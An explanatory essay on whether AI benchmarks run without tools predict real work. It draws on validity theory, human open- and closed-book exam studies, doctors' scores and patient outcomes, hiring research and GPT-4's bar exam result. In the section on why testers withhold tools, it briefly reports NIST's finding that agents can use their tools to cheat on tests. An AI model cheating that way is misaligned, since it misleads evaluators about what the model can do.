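# Do AI tests without tools predict performance on real work?

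## Restricted tests and what they are meant to predict

Developers, buyers and governments judge AI systems largely by their test scores. Many of these tests are restricted, meaning they are run without tools the system would normally have, such as web search, a calculator or a way to run code. A restricted test without search or reference material is also called a closed-book test. An open-tool test lets the system use its tools. People often use restricted scores to predict how well a system will do real work, where it will have the missing tools. The accuracy of that prediction depends on what the test measures and on exactly what they want to predict.

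Suppose a tester asks a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for the average yearly growth rate of Portugal's population between the censuses of 1960 and 2021. To answer correctly without tools, the model must recall both census figures from its training text and work out the compound growth rate over 61 years in its written reasoning. Given a search engine and the programming language Python, the same model can look up the figures and compute the rate in one line of code. It can still go wrong, for instance by mistaking a mid-year estimate for a census count or setting up the formula incorrectly.

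Over a few hundred questions like this one, the closed-book score measures recall and unaided arithmetic, while the open-tool score measures how well the model finds, checks and processes information. The tool gain is the open-tool score minus the closed-book score on the same questions. It can be negative, since a model may replace a correct fact from memory with a wrong one from a web page.

### Benchmarks, tools and harnesses

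A benchmark is a standard test that many testers can run on many models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe benchmarks as collections of questions for assessing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

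A tool is anything outside the model that the model can call on while it works, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a folder of files. A language model by itself only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to turn a written request for a search into an actual search and pass the results back. Many sources call the harness a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that people in the field blur the two words. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes the harness around the model from the evaluation harness, which runs the test and grades the results. It also explains that a test of an AI agent measures the model and its harness together, which matters for every comparison of scores. Deployment is the use of the whole system by real users for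 real work.

Testers may withhold search, withhold calculators and code, or cap the time or the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The cap matters for models that reason at length before answering. On the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of output length up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. But the researchers sorted answers by the length the models happened to produce, and models may well write longest on the questions that are hardest for them, so the result doesn't show that 16,000 is the ideal cap.

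The remaining restriction, weak elicitation, is easier to overlook. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, harness and computing budget. A tester may give the model search and code but run it in a generic harness, whereas a company using it for insurance claims, for example, would build software around it for that purpose. A test with weak elicitation is restricted even if no tools are missing.

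Five benchmarks span the range from closed-book to open:

- GPQA, whose name stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field answer 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts reach only 34% after more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Testers often use its hardest 198 questions, the Diamond subset.
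- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the Center for AI Safety's benchmark: 2,500 expert-written academic questions with short, checkable answers that a quick internet search should not turn up.
- SimpleQA, from the company OpenAI, consists of short factual questions that each have a single correct answer.
- BrowseComp, also from OpenAI, consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web but easy to check.
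- GDPval, again from OpenAI, consists of tasks modelled on the work of professionals in many occupations, with experts comparing the model's product against a human professional's.

"Google-proof" is a claim about people. Non-experts with web access scored 34%, when guessing alone would yield 25%, so search does little for someone who lacks the background to use it. A model that already knows a good deal of chemistry might gain more from search than the non-experts did.

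### Why testers take tools away

One reason to test without tools is to measure the model separately from its tools. If a developer changes how it trains a model and the model's score with tools goes up, the cause may be the new training or an improvement in the search engine. Testing without tools leaves fewer possible explanations for a change in score.

Testers also restrict tools to make scores comparable. Two laboratories can give two models identical text, but their harnesses will differ, so a gap between scores on tests with tools may come from the harnesses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on benchmark testing in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's principles for designing a test include comparability, external validity (whether results hold outside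 the test) and cost control. These principles can conflict, because identical conditions for every model make a comparison fair but may not match how anyone actually uses the models.

Closed-book tests are also easier to repeat. Web pages change, and Anthropic notes that the correct answers to research questions change with them. A tester can run a closed-book test again two years later under the same conditions, although a model's answers will still vary from run to run.

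Restricted tests also take few resources to run. The model answers once and software grades the answer, whereas an agent with tools may take dozens of steps on a single task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot serve every evaluation purpose.

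Finally, restriction stops a model from searching for the answers during the test. NIST has found that agents can use their tools to cheat. Withholding search doesn't prevent the other form of contamination, in which test answers leak into the model's training data. A model trained on the answers can still produce them from memory, so HLE's organisers keep a private set of questions in reserve.

These are all decent reasons, but they have little to do with real work. A test can be cheap, repeatable and fair to every model but still lack validity, meaning that it doesn't predict anything a client cares about.

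### Validity

Psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for describing what tests predict. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the most direct check, in which the investigator gives the test, separately measures the outcome of interest, called the criterion, and computes the correlation between the two. If the investigator measures the criterion some time after the test, the correlation shows the test's predictive validity. For an AI system, the criterion might be the share of its work that clients accept.

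This procedure does not require the test to resemble the job. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test of arranging blocks may predict how well someone does a job, even though the employer does not need workers who can arrange blocks. This is the best argument for restricted tests. If the models that do well without tools are also the ones that do well with them, it does not matter that nobody deploys a model without tools. A work sample, which is a test made of tasks from the job itself or modelled on it, relies much less on such a correlation because it tests the behaviour the employer wants.

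Few studies correlate test scores with real work, and a buyer usually wants a prediction about a job that nobody has studied. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters will not find a study linking GPQA scores to the quality of those letters. It has to infer how well the model will write them from something more general that the test is meant to measure, such as "scientific reasoning". Cronbach and Meehl call this a construct, an attribute that we assume people have and that their test performance is taken to reflect. A score has construct validity if the evidence supports reading it as a measure of that attribute.

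They were writing about people, and their claims may not apply to models. A student who remembers a lot of law is probably good at looking up law too, since both abilities come from years of study. A developer can train a model to search well without teaching it more facts, or teach it more facts without improving its search, so the two abilities may be less closely linked in models than in students.

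The criterion also needs scrutiny. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later trusted it over that sense. Clients sometimes accept polished work that is wrong, so a poor correlation between test scores and client acceptance may be due to a flaw in the test or in the clients' judgment.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways a test can mismeasure its construct, the ability it is meant to assess. He holds that both are present to some degree in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the ability. Scores can be too low, as when a chemistry test is so wordy that poor readers fail it, or too high, as when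 some candidates have already seen a test passage.

Taking a tool away can cause either fault. A closed-book test of legal research leaves out choosing search terms and discovering that a later ruling has overturned a case, which are a good part of legal research. A maths test without a calculator may penalise slips in multiplication when it is supposed to test reasoning. The paper that introduced GSM8K addressed this problem by giving its model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have gone further and let models answer with an expression for the scoring software to evaluate, so that scores would not depend on whether a tester had supplied the calculator.

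Removing tools can also correct faults in a test. Someone may want to know what a model remembers about drug interactions, perhaps because it will run on a device with no connection. If the model can search during the test, it can answer without relying on memory, so the test no longer measures what it remembers. Search can also make a benchmark easy for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, if the answers are on a public web page. Removing search prevents the model from looking them up.

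A ban on a tool can shape a test's questions in ways that remain when the tool is allowed again. AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. Bean and colleagues observe that success on such problems would not predict success with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Giving the model a calculator for the test would not fix this, because the questions would still not include those harder numbers.

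Whether a restriction is a fault therefore depends on how the score will be used. Messick says the reading load in the wordy chemistry test is relevant if the aim is only to predict performance in a job that requires reading. Similarly, mental arithmetic is relevant to predicting how well a model will work without a calculator, but not to predicting its performance in most deployments.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treats the interpretation of a score as an argument, a chain of inferences that each rest on assumptions. Examining each inference is a way to find the argument's weak point. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists four links in Kane's framework: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. Suppose a model gets 80% on a closed-book law test. Scoring turns the model's text into marks of right and wrong, and fails if the grading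 software rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format. Generalisation is the inference from 80% on these questions to about 80% on others of the same kind. Extrapolation is the inference from the test to legal work with databases and files. The implications link leads to an action, such as buying the model for a law firm.

Larger samples and better grading strengthen the first two links but not extrapolation. Kane says extrapolation rests on assumptions about how the tested behaviour relates to the target behaviour, such as that both draw on the same processes. He adds that such arguments usually fail because an assumption is doubtful, rather than because the logic is faulty, and that hidden assumptions are especially troublesome. With a restricted test, the hidden assumption is that performance without tools correlates with performance with them.

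Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity, though even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs counted as evidence. Only 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, the closest the review comes to measuring checks on extrapolation, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so generalisation often went unexamined too. The review omits benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences, which could be better or worse on these measures.

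Pooling benchmarks can reduce errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, but not errors they all share. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that reliable benchmarks are only a means to reliable estimates of ability, and that many separate measurements of, say, mathematical reasoning should improve the estimate even if each has problems. But if all the benchmarks withhold a calculator, averaging their scores will not remove the error this causes.

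### Level, ranking, trend and threshold

People may want a test score to predict any of four things about real work: how much of it a model will do acceptably, which of several models will do it best, how fast models are improving at it, or whether a model has passed some threshold that matters for a decision. A test can predict one of these well and another badly.

Here is an invented example with eight models. The middle column gives each model's score on a restricted test, and the last column gives the share of its jobs that clients accepted when it worked with tools.

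| Model | Restricted score (rank) | Jobs accepted (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% (1) | 61% (3) |
| B | 86% (2) | 66% (1) |
| C | 85% (3) | 59% (4) |
| D | 83% (4) | 64% (2) |
| E | 60% (5) | 35% (6) |
| F | 52% (6) | 38% (5) |
| G | 41% (7) | 22% (7) |
| H | 30% (8) | 15% (8) |

The restricted score is a poor forecast of the level of performance on real work, overstating it by between 14 and 27 percentage points. Subtracting the average overshoot, about 21 points, brings every forecast to within seven points of the truth, but calculating that average requires measuring the real work first. The makers of a benchmark also influence the level of scores by their choice of questions. HLE's organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer, so low scores at its launch were partly a result of the design, as the organisers say. An average success rate may also be the wrong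 level to forecast. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

The models' two rankings seem to agree much more closely. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation, or rho, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). If *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks, rho is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). In the table, *n* is 8 and *S* is 12, so rho is 1 − 72/504, or 0.86.

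Suppose a buyer is considering only the four best models. Among A, B, C and D the sum is 10, and rho is 1 − 60/60, which is zero. The test has not changed, but the 0.86 came mostly from the gap between the strong models and the weak ones, and the buyer has left the weak ones out. A correlation falls when the candidates are all of similar ability, an effect called range restriction. A test with a high correlation across several generations of models may therefore not help a buyer choose among the current leaders, and a low correlation among the leaders does not show that the test is worthless. With four models, chance alone can produce almost any value of rho. Messick lists small samples and narrow score ranges among the reasons investigators sometimes have to do without criterion studies.

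Rankings can also shift for reasons unrelated to tools. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) compared model rankings on different benchmark items about the same subject. Models at the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism could fall nearly to the bottom when they had to complete a passage instead. So if a restricted test and an open-tool test rank models differently, either the tools or the question format could be responsible.

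To see how well the test tracks progress over time, suppose model E came out a year before model A. Over that year the restricted score rose by 28 points and the share of accepted jobs by 26, so the test tracked it well. It cannot do so for much longer, because model A's successor can gain at most 12 points, however much better it is at the work. HLE's organisers built their benchmark because leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test.

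Trends can also diverge when scores are well below the maximum. The Princeton University researchers ran 14 models from three companies through more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only marginally. Reliability here chiefly means whether a model gives consistent results, copes with rewording and can tell when it is likely to fail. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and they measured reliability on benchmarks, not in deployment. Still, the accuracy trend alone would mislead a client deciding how closely to check a model's work.

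Suppose a firm will use any model whose work clients accept at least 60% of the time. Models A, B and D qualify, and C does not. No cut-off on the restricted test sorts them correctly, because D scored 83% and C scored 85%, so any cut-off low enough to include D also includes C. A rank correlation of 0.86 does not prevent such errors, because they depend on the few models near the threshold.

Kane analyses a similar case in human testing, an algebra test that places college students in calculus if they reach a cut-off score and in a remedial course if they do not. The placement assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra it requires, and that the cut-off is in the right place. It also assumes that the remedial course works, and that students who passed would have gained little from taking it. A correlation between test scores and calculus grades is not enough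 to establish all of these assumptions. The right cut-off depends partly on whether it is worse to hold back a student who was ready or to pass one who was not, and Kane includes such value judgements among the assumptions that someone has to defend.

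## Human examinations: closed books, calculators and later job performance

Schools and licensing boards gave examinations without books or calculators long before anyone tested a language model. Researchers have compared the results with open-book scores, and sometimes with the candidates' later job performance. People who hear that a model has passed a medical or law examination draw on their experience with human candidates, who usually turn out to be competent if they pass.

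### Closed and open books

Durning, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations*, reviewed 37 studies published up to June 2013, 30 of which covered examination performance. Those 30 typically found either no significant difference or better results on the closed-book examination, particularly where students had prepared more for it.

Preparation probably explains much of this. A student who expects to have the textbook in the exam may not read it beforehand. Hardly any of the students had sat an open-book exam before, and some teachers set harder questions when candidates can look things up. The review therefore compares two whole ways of running a course, so it is weak evidence about the effect of adding a book to an otherwise identical test. Its evidence is also narrow, since 34 of the 37 studies came from single institutions and only one included practising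 physicians.

Much of this does not apply to a model, because its training is over before the tester decides whether to allow search. One of the teachers' arguments for closed books does not apply either. *Does the Format of an Assessment (Closed Book or Open Book)* (2023), a review of effects on learning, reports that people forget less after a closed-book test, but a model's weights do not change while it takes one. The more useful human studies keep the candidates and questions roughly constant and vary only the access to references.

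American medical boards have run several studies of open-book examinations. Many doctors who sat the boards' periodic examinations to stay certified had complained that closed-book tests did not resemble their practice, where they look things up all day. Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, randomly assigned 825 physicians to a closed-book or open-book version of the same internal medicine examination, with either the usual time or 15 minutes extra. The open-book groups could use UpToDate, a clinical reference that many doctors consult at work. They spent an average of 110 seconds on each question, compared with 79 for the closed-book groups, and opened the reference on 45% of the 120 questions, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017).

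Discrimination, a measure of how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones, rose from 0.34 to 0.39 when the reference was available. Kuehn (2017), reporting the trial for Medscape, noted that more skilled physicians seemed to gain more from the reference than less skilled ones. A statistical analysis indicated that the versions with and without the reference measured the same single factor. In a statement from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2017), Lipner concluded that the open-book examination had not become merely a test of information retrieval.

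This is good but indirect evidence that doctors rank in much the same order on a closed-book examination as they do when they can use a reference. Each physician took only one version, so the trial could not measure how much individual doctors' ranks would change between the two. The examination did not count towards certification, so some participants may not have tried very hard. ABIM, which runs the real examination, employed most of the researchers, and the supplier of UpToDate was a potential vendor for the open-book version.

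References had a clearer effect on the level of scores in *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References on a Maintenance of Certification Examination* (2018), a study of 546 physicians in one medical subspecialty. After adjustment for scores on their original certification examination, physicians with references averaged 534 and those without averaged 473. But those with references were about 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left. A test that allows a tool but too little time to use it replaces one restriction with another, as can an AI test that provides a search engine but a small token budget.

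Family doctors in the United States can replace the one-day examination with a longitudinal assessment, which sends them questions every quarter and lets them consult references. Virani, Fleischer and Peterson used earlier results to predict what each doctor would have scored on the one-day version. Almanac's *Changes in Family Medicine Certification Examination Performance in Longitudinal Assessment* (2025) reports that doctors on the new format scored 39 points above prediction on average. Those who did well beat their predictions by 100 points, while those predicted to fail scored lower than predicted. The average gain would have been a poor forecast for nearly everyone, but the pass mark still worked as before because scores near it barely moved.

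Access to references may not be the main cause of that pattern. The new format also gives doctors more time per question and immediate feedback, and it spreads the questions over years. Doctors chose which format to take, although the researchers adjusted for that. Still, the pattern fits the ABIM trial, in which the stronger doctors also gained more.

Medical students at Imperial College London showed the opposite pattern, with scores closer together when the exam was open-book. Because of the pandemic, the college let second-year students sit their basic science paper at home in 2020 with free use of the internet. Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, compared these 337 students with the 320 who sat the previous year's paper closed-book. The mean rose from 72.1% to 85.7%, and the gap between the students at the 25th and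 75th percentiles shrank from 14.9 points to 6.2.

Scores rose by 15.7 percentage points on questions of pure recall, where Davies and colleagues had expected the largest gain, and by 14.0 points on questions requiring understanding or application. The two years' papers shared only 16 of their 128 questions, and nobody supervised the students at home, so easier questions or collusion could account for some of the rise. The college's final-year examination, which concentrates on clinical reasoning, went open-book in the same year, a change described in *High‐stakes, remote‐access, open‐book examinations* (Sam, Reid and Amin, 2020). Its median mark was the same as the year before.

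A plausible reading of these results is that references help most those who lack an easily found fact, but that when a question requires judgement, they help most those who already know what to look for. For example, a second-year student can type "which hormone" into a search engine, but a doctor treating an elderly patient on nine drugs has to suspect an interaction before looking it up. If this reading is right, the size of the gain from a tool, and whether stronger or weaker candidates benefit more, would depend on the questions as much as on the tool.

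### Calculators and formula sheets

Most research on calculators is about whether they harm learning, and covers how they affect a test only incidentally. Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000, updated as a journal article in 2003) pooled 307 effects from 53 studies that compared pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who did not. When the test allowed calculators, the calculator group did better at both routine operations and problem solving, at every grade and ability level. When the test forbade them, the group still did better at problem solving. In routine operations, only low-ability pupils and average high school students did better, and there was no difference for the others.

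So the choice of test changed the apparent value of the same lessons. A school that tested its pupils only without calculators would have underestimated what they could do with them. Ellington also concluded that pupils should benefit most when they have calculators in both lessons and tests. Similarly, when developers have trained a model to use a code interpreter, a test without the interpreter leaves out a skill that the training was meant to produce. Ellington's analysis does not show whether the pupils who do best without calculators also do best with them, so it cannot establish whether rankings on one test predict rankings on the other.

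Examination boards have had to decide which kinds of help change what a paper tests. In the United Kingdom, the Joint Council for Qualifications' rules (JCQ, 2025) allow calculators in many examinations but ban any that store text, dictionaries, databanks or mathematical formulae, or that can communicate with the internet. Some papers allow calculators in only one part. Under these rules, a calculator may do the candidate's arithmetic but may not supply formulae the candidate is supposed to remember. Testers of AI systems can make the same distinction by allowing code execution without search.

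Whether exams allow calculators depends on the subject. In *Decisions on regulating use of calculators in new GCSEs*, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, chose to require that assessments be fit for purpose rather than regulate how exam boards achieve this. It also invited boards to explain their approach where calculator use is important to an assessment's validity.

An exam's purpose determines which aids candidates may use, as formula sheets show. Ofqual's *Proposed changes to the assessment of mathematics, physics and combined science GCSEs* records a decision to keep giving 16-year-olds the formulae and equations they need. The decision followed a change in what the Department for Education expected pupils to know. In the United States, College Board's *Digital SAT Brings Student-Friendly Changes* announced that the SAT, a university admissions test, would allow calculators throughout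 its mathematics section. These bodies were deciding which abilities the score should represent, so they didn't need to find out whether a calculator raises scores.

### Doctors' scores and their patients

Medicine offers the best evidence that closed-book exam scores predict real work, because hospitals record deaths. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) compared patients' death rates across about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania with their foreign-trained doctors' scores on the clinical knowledge part of the US licensing examination. Mortality was 0.2% lower in relative terms for each additional point, or about 4% lower for a difference of 20 points, roughly one standard deviation.

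A larger study has since reached a similar conclusion. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 admissions of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter on the initial certification examination were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days than patients whose doctors had scored in the bottom quarter. The study compared doctors in the same hospital and allowed for differences between patients.

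Since 3.5% of patients died within seven days, an 8% relative difference is about three deaths per 1,000 admissions. That would matter a great deal to a health system but would not help much in choosing between two doctors. By 30 days the relative difference in mortality had fallen to 3.5%, and there was no association with readmission.

More surprisingly, the researchers found no association between the same outcomes and the final ratings supervisors gave trainee doctors in residency, the years of hospital training before certification. The estimate for seven-day mortality was uncertain, ranging from a 5% reduction to an 11% increase, so a modest benefit remains possible. Yet the examination predicted deaths even though it was taken away from patients, while ratings from people who had watched the doctors work did not. A measurement taken close to the job is therefore not necessarily a good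 predictor. Supervisors may be reluctant to mark down a colleague, or may reward qualities that have little to do with patient survival.

ABIM now has comparable results for an open-book test. Its Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment sends doctors up to 30 questions every three months, which they may answer with references. According to ABIM (2025), among more than 4,000 hospital doctors, patients of the top-scoring quarter had 8% lower seven-day mortality and 5% fewer readmissions than patients of the bottom-scoring quarter. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) summarises a later study in which general internists with higher scores provided less low-value care.

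The two figures of 8% can't show whether opening the book changes how well a test predicts performance, because the doctors, questions and years all differed. Nobody has given both tests to the same doctors and compared how well each predicts performance. The open-book study also used patients treated in the two years before the doctors took the test, so strictly speaking it did not measure whether scores predict later performance. A doctor who has had a bad run of cases might study afterwards and score better, which would make the link between scores and performance look weaker than it is.

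*Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, published in Sensible Medicine, attacks the open-book study and complains that ABIM has no good evidence that its programme improves patients' outcomes. ABIM does have a financial interest in the answer, since it charges doctors for the tests. But the objection is mostly about whether taking the test makes doctors better. A test can predict performance by identifying better doctors, even if taking it improves no one.

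### Lawyers, and hiring in general

The evidence for law is much weaker. Shultz and Zedeck (2011), in *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*, interviewed lawyers, judges, clients and others and identified 26 factors that make a lawyer effective, including negotiation, writing, listening and practical judgement. They also gathered ratings of more than a thousand graduates of two Californian law schools. Scores on the LSAT, the American law school admissions test, were at best weakly related to a minority of the factors. Scott, Goggin and colleagues (2023), in *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test*, made a more direct comparison using the bar examination, which American law graduates must pass to practise. Among recently licensed lawyers in Nevada, bar scores were again only weakly linked to ratings of effectiveness.

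Neither result shows that legal knowledge is unimportant. Everyone in the California studies had been admitted to a selective law school, and everyone in the Nevada study had passed the bar. This restricted range of ability will have lowered the correlations in both states. Job performance was also measured less well than in medicine, because colleagues' ratings of a lawyer are more subjective than records of patient deaths.

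Industrial psychologists have argued for decades about how much to correct for range restriction. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gave the estimates that dominated the field for more than 20 years. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered nearly all of them. The table shows the estimated correlation between each selection method and later job performance.

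| Method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The argument depends on a standard formula for estimating the correlation among all applicants. An employer can measure job performance only among the people it hired, whose test scores may be more alike than those of all applicants. Let *r* be the correlation observed among those hired, and let *U* be the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation among those hired. The corrected correlation is *rU*/√(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)). If *r* is 0.25, the corrected figure is 0.36 when *U* is 1.5 and 0.27 when *U* is 1.1.

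Earlier researchers had mostly taken their values of *U* from studies in which the employer used the test to hire people, then applied those values to all studies, including the many that gave the test to existing staff. Sackett and colleagues objected that this correction inflated the estimates, because those staff had been hired by other means and the range of their scores would usually have narrowed little. They recommended making no correction unless there was sound evidence of how much the range had narrowed. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that existing staff are also a selected group, because employers hire on education and interviews, which correlate with test scores, and weak performers leave. They argued that making no correction therefore gives an estimate that is too low.

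Sackett and colleagues seem right that nobody should apply a large correction without knowing *U*, and their critics are right that *U* is rarely exactly 1. The true figure for cognitive ability is probably between the two columns, nearer the lower one. The fall in the figure for work samples, by contrast, largely reflects a newer collection of studies that had already found a lower correlation.

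Even the higher correlations leave much of the variation in job performance unexplained. If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.51 means that the higher scorer of two random applicants is the better worker about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is 63% at a correlation of 0.40 and 60% at 0.31.

In the 2022 estimates, job knowledge tests, which are usually taken from memory, predict job performance at least as well as work samples, in which candidates do part of the job itself. The estimates are too uncertain to show that knowledge tests are better, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a more realistic test must be a better predictor. They are also the best support in the human literature for closed-book testing.

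Applying the correction to AI models would be harder still, because they have no natural applicant pool. An employer can identify who applied for a job, but the pool of models could be every model ever released, those on sale this year, or the three that a buyer can afford. Each choice gives a different *U* and a different corrected correlation.

### GPT-4 takes the bar examination

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, which would place it around the top 10% of candidates. The model had no search engine or legal database. Newspapers widely reported the result, and for a while it was the standard example of AI catching up with professionals.

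Martínez (2024) reports in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* that GPT-4's top-10% ranking seemed to come from results for the February sitting in Illinois, when many candidates are retaking the examination after failing in July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile of July candidates, the 62nd of first-time candidates and the 48th of those who passed. On the essays, which come closest to a lawyer's daily work, it scored at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. Martínez also questioned the essay marks because OpenAI had not followed the bar examiners' own marking procedure.

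GPT-4's score of 298 was the same in every comparison and was high enough to pass in every state that uses the examination, so the claim that it could pass held up much better than the claim about its percentile. A percentile depends on who else took the test, and comparing a model with people who had already failed once does little to help a client decide whether to trust it with a contract.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had objected on other grounds within a week of GPT-4's release. In *GPT-4 and Professional Benchmarks* (2023) they made two arguments, the first being that the model might have seen the answers in training. On Codeforces, a website of programming competitions, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before its training data ended in September 2021, but none published just afterwards. They saw no reason to think that examination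 questions were any different.

Later work suggests this worry was reasonable. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, and found 13.8% of them online with their answers. They also had GPT-4o reword 100 questions without changing the knowledge required to answer them. When the reworded questions described key people or things indirectly instead of naming them, average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, and accuracy in law fell by almost 20 points.

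Familiar wording had inflated the six models' scores, but the models ranked in the same order on the original questions and the indirect ones. On a second set of rewritten questions, GPT-4o moved from fourth place to second, but GPT-4o had written them, which may have helped it. The figure for law is also rough, because each subject had about 17 questions. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 29% on the original questions, although its developer had reported about 91% on MMLU, so something was probably wrong with how the researchers ran it or read its answers.

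Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that professional examinations, even with entirely new questions, test subject knowledge much more than practical skills. Knowledge is easier to test on paper, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering bar questions. The emphasis on knowledge does limited harm when the candidate is a person, but it favours language models because knowledge is what they are best at. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended studying how professionals use these models and how this affects their work.

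Their examples date from when models mostly answered questions in a single reply. Models now work for hours with tools, and in many fields they do far more of the job than GPT-4 could. This progress does not refute the argument that GPT-4's bar exam score gave little information either way about its usefulness to a lawyer, because a model can be excellent at legal work even if its bar score is a poor reason to think so.

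### Recall without practice

Doctors have always needed more than an examination to be certified. The physicians whom Gray and colleagues studied had spent four years in medical school and at least three more treating patients under supervision before they took it. The study shows that among people with that experience, those who remember more have fewer patients die. It cannot show what would happen to the patients of someone who had memorised the textbooks but never entered a hospital, because no board would license that person. A model that has only read about medicine is far more like that person than like a doctor in the bottom quarter.

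The pass mark also depends on assumptions about human candidates. A bar examiner can leave out how to calm a frightened client or notice that a document is missing, because candidates will probably learn both in three years of law school and a few years of supervised work. The examiner chose the mark with such candidates in mind. The assumptions that Kane would want someone to defend are mostly false for a model, so the mark doesn't reliably separate competent models from incompetent ones.

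Recall is also weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person. People forget what they do not use, so a doctor who remembers how to adjust the dose of a rare drug for kidney disease has probably prescribed it or studied unusually hard. That experience or diligence also helps with the rest of the doctor's work. A model may remember the same fact because it appeared on several hundred web pages, so a buyer can infer hardly anything from its recall about whether it will ask for the patient's kidney function before recommending a dose.

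Models do get some practice, however, because developers now train them by setting tasks, often with tools, and rewarding success. A model may have attempted an enormous number of programming problems, with software checking each answer. It has probably had much less practice at work that cannot be checked automatically, such as advising a family on a disputed will. The link between knowledge and skill found in humans may therefore hold better for models in programming than in law. If so, a closed-book coding score deserves more trust as a predictor of real work than a closed-book bar exam score.

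Part of the link between closed-book scores and job performance does not depend on how the knowledge was acquired. Durning and colleagues point out that physicians need knowledge to guide a search and to fit new information with what they already know. The same should be true of a model. One that does not know that two drugs can interact has no particular reason to search for the interaction, and one that knows little pharmacology will struggle to tell a good source from a bad one. In the ABIM trial, as this reasoning predicts, the better physicians gained more from the same reference. This is a reason to expect a model's closed-book knowledge to matter even when it can search.

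The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor goes further and relies on correlation alone, whatever the mechanism. Abilities correlate across models too, so those that do well on one sort of test tend to do well on others. As in Cronbach and Meehl's example of the blocks, a buyer doesn't need to know why models that do well on exams make good assistants, as long as they do. A bar score could then help to rank models for legal work even if it measured nothing that lawyers do.

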